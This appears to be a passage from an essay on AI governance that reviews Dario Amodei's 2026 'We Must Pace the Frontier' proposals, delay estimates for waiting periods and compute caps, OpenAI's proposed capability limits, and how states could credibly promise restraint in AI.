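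Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued for slowing down without stopping. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), proposed three steps that roughly match the three duties. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei had become more worried because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

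In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely. This is a promise to refrain unilaterally, but Anthropic decides when it applies. If every company makes a promise like this, the one most optimistic about safety will continue the longest, as the unilateralist's curse would lead us to expect.

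Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). He calls this a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

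The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because the company's other research continues. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its next model much safer, but a company may gain little time for everyone else by delaying one of its own projects.

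Amodei also proposes a waiting period during which a company may not use its newest model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and he wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable, with auditors checking how they use it.

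| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One company puts off one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

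All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or from its model, so they don't confirm one another. But if they are even roughly right, only the cap would provide the year or more that Amodei wanted.

Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on a slowdown. American companies would start again only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Henry Smyth proposed much the same for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The United States could risk waiting then because it had a large stock of atomic bombs and could probably catch up within months. Amodei estimates that American AI is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese AI, and a rival that got ahead might use its AI to get further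 ahead. A long pause would therefore be riskier, but there is time for a short one while the two governments talk.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. That is good advice if only one company is developing frontier AI. When several are, each endangers everyone, so if one stops, it removes only its own part of the danger. The others may also slow down if they are no longer racing it.

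Amodei hopes to influence other AI companies by staying ahead of them. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic would show that careful methods can succeed, and other companies would copy them to avoid losing staff and customers. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. In the race model, adding a team usually raises the risk. Anthropic has added one in the hope of making all the teams more careful, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

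Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should set its own pace at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning. A rule that slowed everyone equally might suit the leader well. That is a reason to let people with nothing to gain decide on the rule, as Kent suggested for particle colliders, though it doesn't make the rule a bad one.

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits together and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such conditional restraint needs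 a measure that rivals can check. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a measure, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

A shared numerical limit would make cheating easier to spot, but companies might obey it and still make their models more dangerous in ways the number doesn't measure. Similarly, after the naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the countries that had signed it began competing to build large cruisers just below the limit.

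### Promises between states

A state that gets far ahead in AI may frighten its rivals even if it means them no harm. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use "restraint" for this promise about use, and leave aside the option of not building the technology. They worry that a rival might otherwise start a war to stop the United States from getting so far ahead, even at the risk of nuclear war.

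They describe two ways a country can reassure a rival. One is a costly signal, such as a public promise that the country could not break without badly damaging its reputation. The other is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make it very hard or impossible for the country to attack the rival later.

Costly signals have two problems. First, a penalty that looks huge today might seem trivial to a government whose AI had made it vastly richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait and then break its word. Second, even if today's leaders are sincere, their successors may not be, and great power may tempt even sincere leaders to want more.

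Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it hard to make a believable promise if a rival were certain that it was about to gain overwhelming power, and easier if the rival had doubts. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give any country such power, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50 percent chance that it would then attack. If these chances are independent, the rival sees a 12.5 percent risk of being destroyed. If American promises lowered only the last chance, from 50 to 20 percent, the risk would fall to 5 percent. That might be low enough to prevent a war, even though the rival still didn't trust the United States.

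A government's promise about how it will use an AI offers no protection if people lose control of it, because the government's intentions would then make no difference. To guard against that danger, states would need to promise not to build the AI, or not to build it yet. This promise is easier to check in one way, because inspectors can count chips and data centres but can't verify what a future leader will intend. It is also easier to keep before anyone has the technology, because nobody yet has the power that would tempt them to break it. A country that is sure it is about to win the race has little reason to agree to stop, so rivals have the best chance of an agreement while neither knows who is ahead.
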